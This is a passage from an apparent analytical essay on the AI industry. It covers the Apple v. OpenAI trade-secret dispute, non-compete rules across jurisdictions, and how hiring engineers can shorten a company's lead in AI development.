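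OpenAI denies the allegations and says in *Apple is getting this wrong* (2026) that it neither has nor wants Apple's secrets. At a hearing on 14 October, Judge Edward Davila said he was "highly likely" to grant an injunction (Claims Journal, *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He's 'Likely' to Side With iPhone Maker*, 2026). He was less keen on Apple's request to inspect every device that held its secrets, and Apple's lawyer answered that the search would cover only a few of the 400. That day OpenAI also alleged that an employee who had returned to Apple had sent more than a hundred confidential OpenAI files to personal accounts. Apple said it had found no evidence of this.

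The two companies then reached an agreement, which Davila approved on 16 October. The defendants will not use or disclose Apple's confidential information, and they will let Apple's expert examine copies of devices and accounts that contain it. The Dispute Index's *Apple sues OpenAI over trade secrets taken by former employees* (2026) notes that the agreement does not decide whether anyone took trade secrets. Later that month, the court ordered OpenAI to hand over more details about its employees' devices and its recruitment, according to AppleInsider's *Judge grants yet more of Apple's requests for OpenAI information* (2026).

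All of these measures target files, devices and identifiable information. The agreement lets the former Apple engineers keep working on OpenAI's hardware, with whatever they learned in years of making iPhones. MBHB's *Apple v. OpenAI*, a law firm's note, predicts that OpenAI will argue that much of what Apple calls secret is general engineering knowledge of this sort. If the case reaches trial, the court may have to decide which parts of an experienced engineer's knowledge are trade secrets and which are general knowledge.

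### Non-competes

A company could avoid having to identify its secrets by stopping employees from leaving to work for a rival. Non-compete terms do this for a fixed period, but California, where many of the leading AI companies are based, enforces almost none of them. China allows them for up to two years if the employer pays compensation, and Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had used terms of up to a year for some staff in Britain.

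Non-compete agreements reduce movement between employers. A 2009 study by Marx, Strumsky and Fleming found that after Michigan began to enforce them in 1985, apparently by accident, inventors there became about 8% less likely to change employers, relative to inventors in comparable states. The effect was stronger for inventors whose skills were specific to their firm.

A year's delay under a non-compete would reduce the value of some kinds of knowledge much more than others. Open-weight models follow closed ones within months, so many of an engineer's secrets would be stale or public by the time the engineer could start a new job. Judgement about training runs should last longer, although it might also fade without practice. A non-compete therefore protects best against the loss of relational knowledge, such as an engineer's secrets, which trade-secret law already partly covers.

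### Hiring and the length of a lead

Governments and companies that worry about losing an AI lead have mostly tried to guard chips, model weights and documents. Good security can stop an outsider from copying the weights, but it can't stop an engineer from resigning and taking what they know to a rival, even if they take no files. If the rival wants to build its own next model, the engineer may be more useful than the weights.

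A company can limit what departing researchers take with them by telling each employee only what the job requires. But then its engineers will repeat one another's mistakes, and nobody will know enough to notice that a fault in the data explains a strange benchmark result. Paying people enough to stay avoids these problems, but it can be expensive, as Meta's offers show.

Hiring also makes it harder to estimate how long an advantage will last. Suppose a company finds a better training method and publishes it ten months later. Epoch AI uses three months as an illustrative length for a new training run, so an analyst who tracks only publications would expect a rival to have a model trained with the method in month 13. If an engineer who understands the method joins the rival in month three, the model could appear in month six. The law may forbid the engineer to explain the method, but an interview,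 a hint or a well-chosen experiment could have much the same effect.

It would be just as wrong to assume that everything an engineer knows arrives with the engineer. Singh and Agrawal's hiring firms left much of the work of building on a recruit's ideas to the recruit, and many of the star analysts did worse after moving. Hiring in the other direction matters as well. In the earlier example of a leader that stayed 200 unwritten discoveries ahead, the lead would halve to 100 if hiring let rivals learn a tenth of the outstanding ones each year instead of a twentieth. If the leader's own recruits meanwhile raised its discoveries from 10 a year to 15, the lead would be

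15/(1/10) = 150.

An analyst would put the lead at 200 if they ignored hiring and at 100 if they counted only the departures. A better estimate would require knowing which teams people left, what they had worked on and what their new colleagues could do a year later. Companies have that information about their own staff, but outsiders mostly learn about well-known researchers, who may not be the people who know why the last training run failed.
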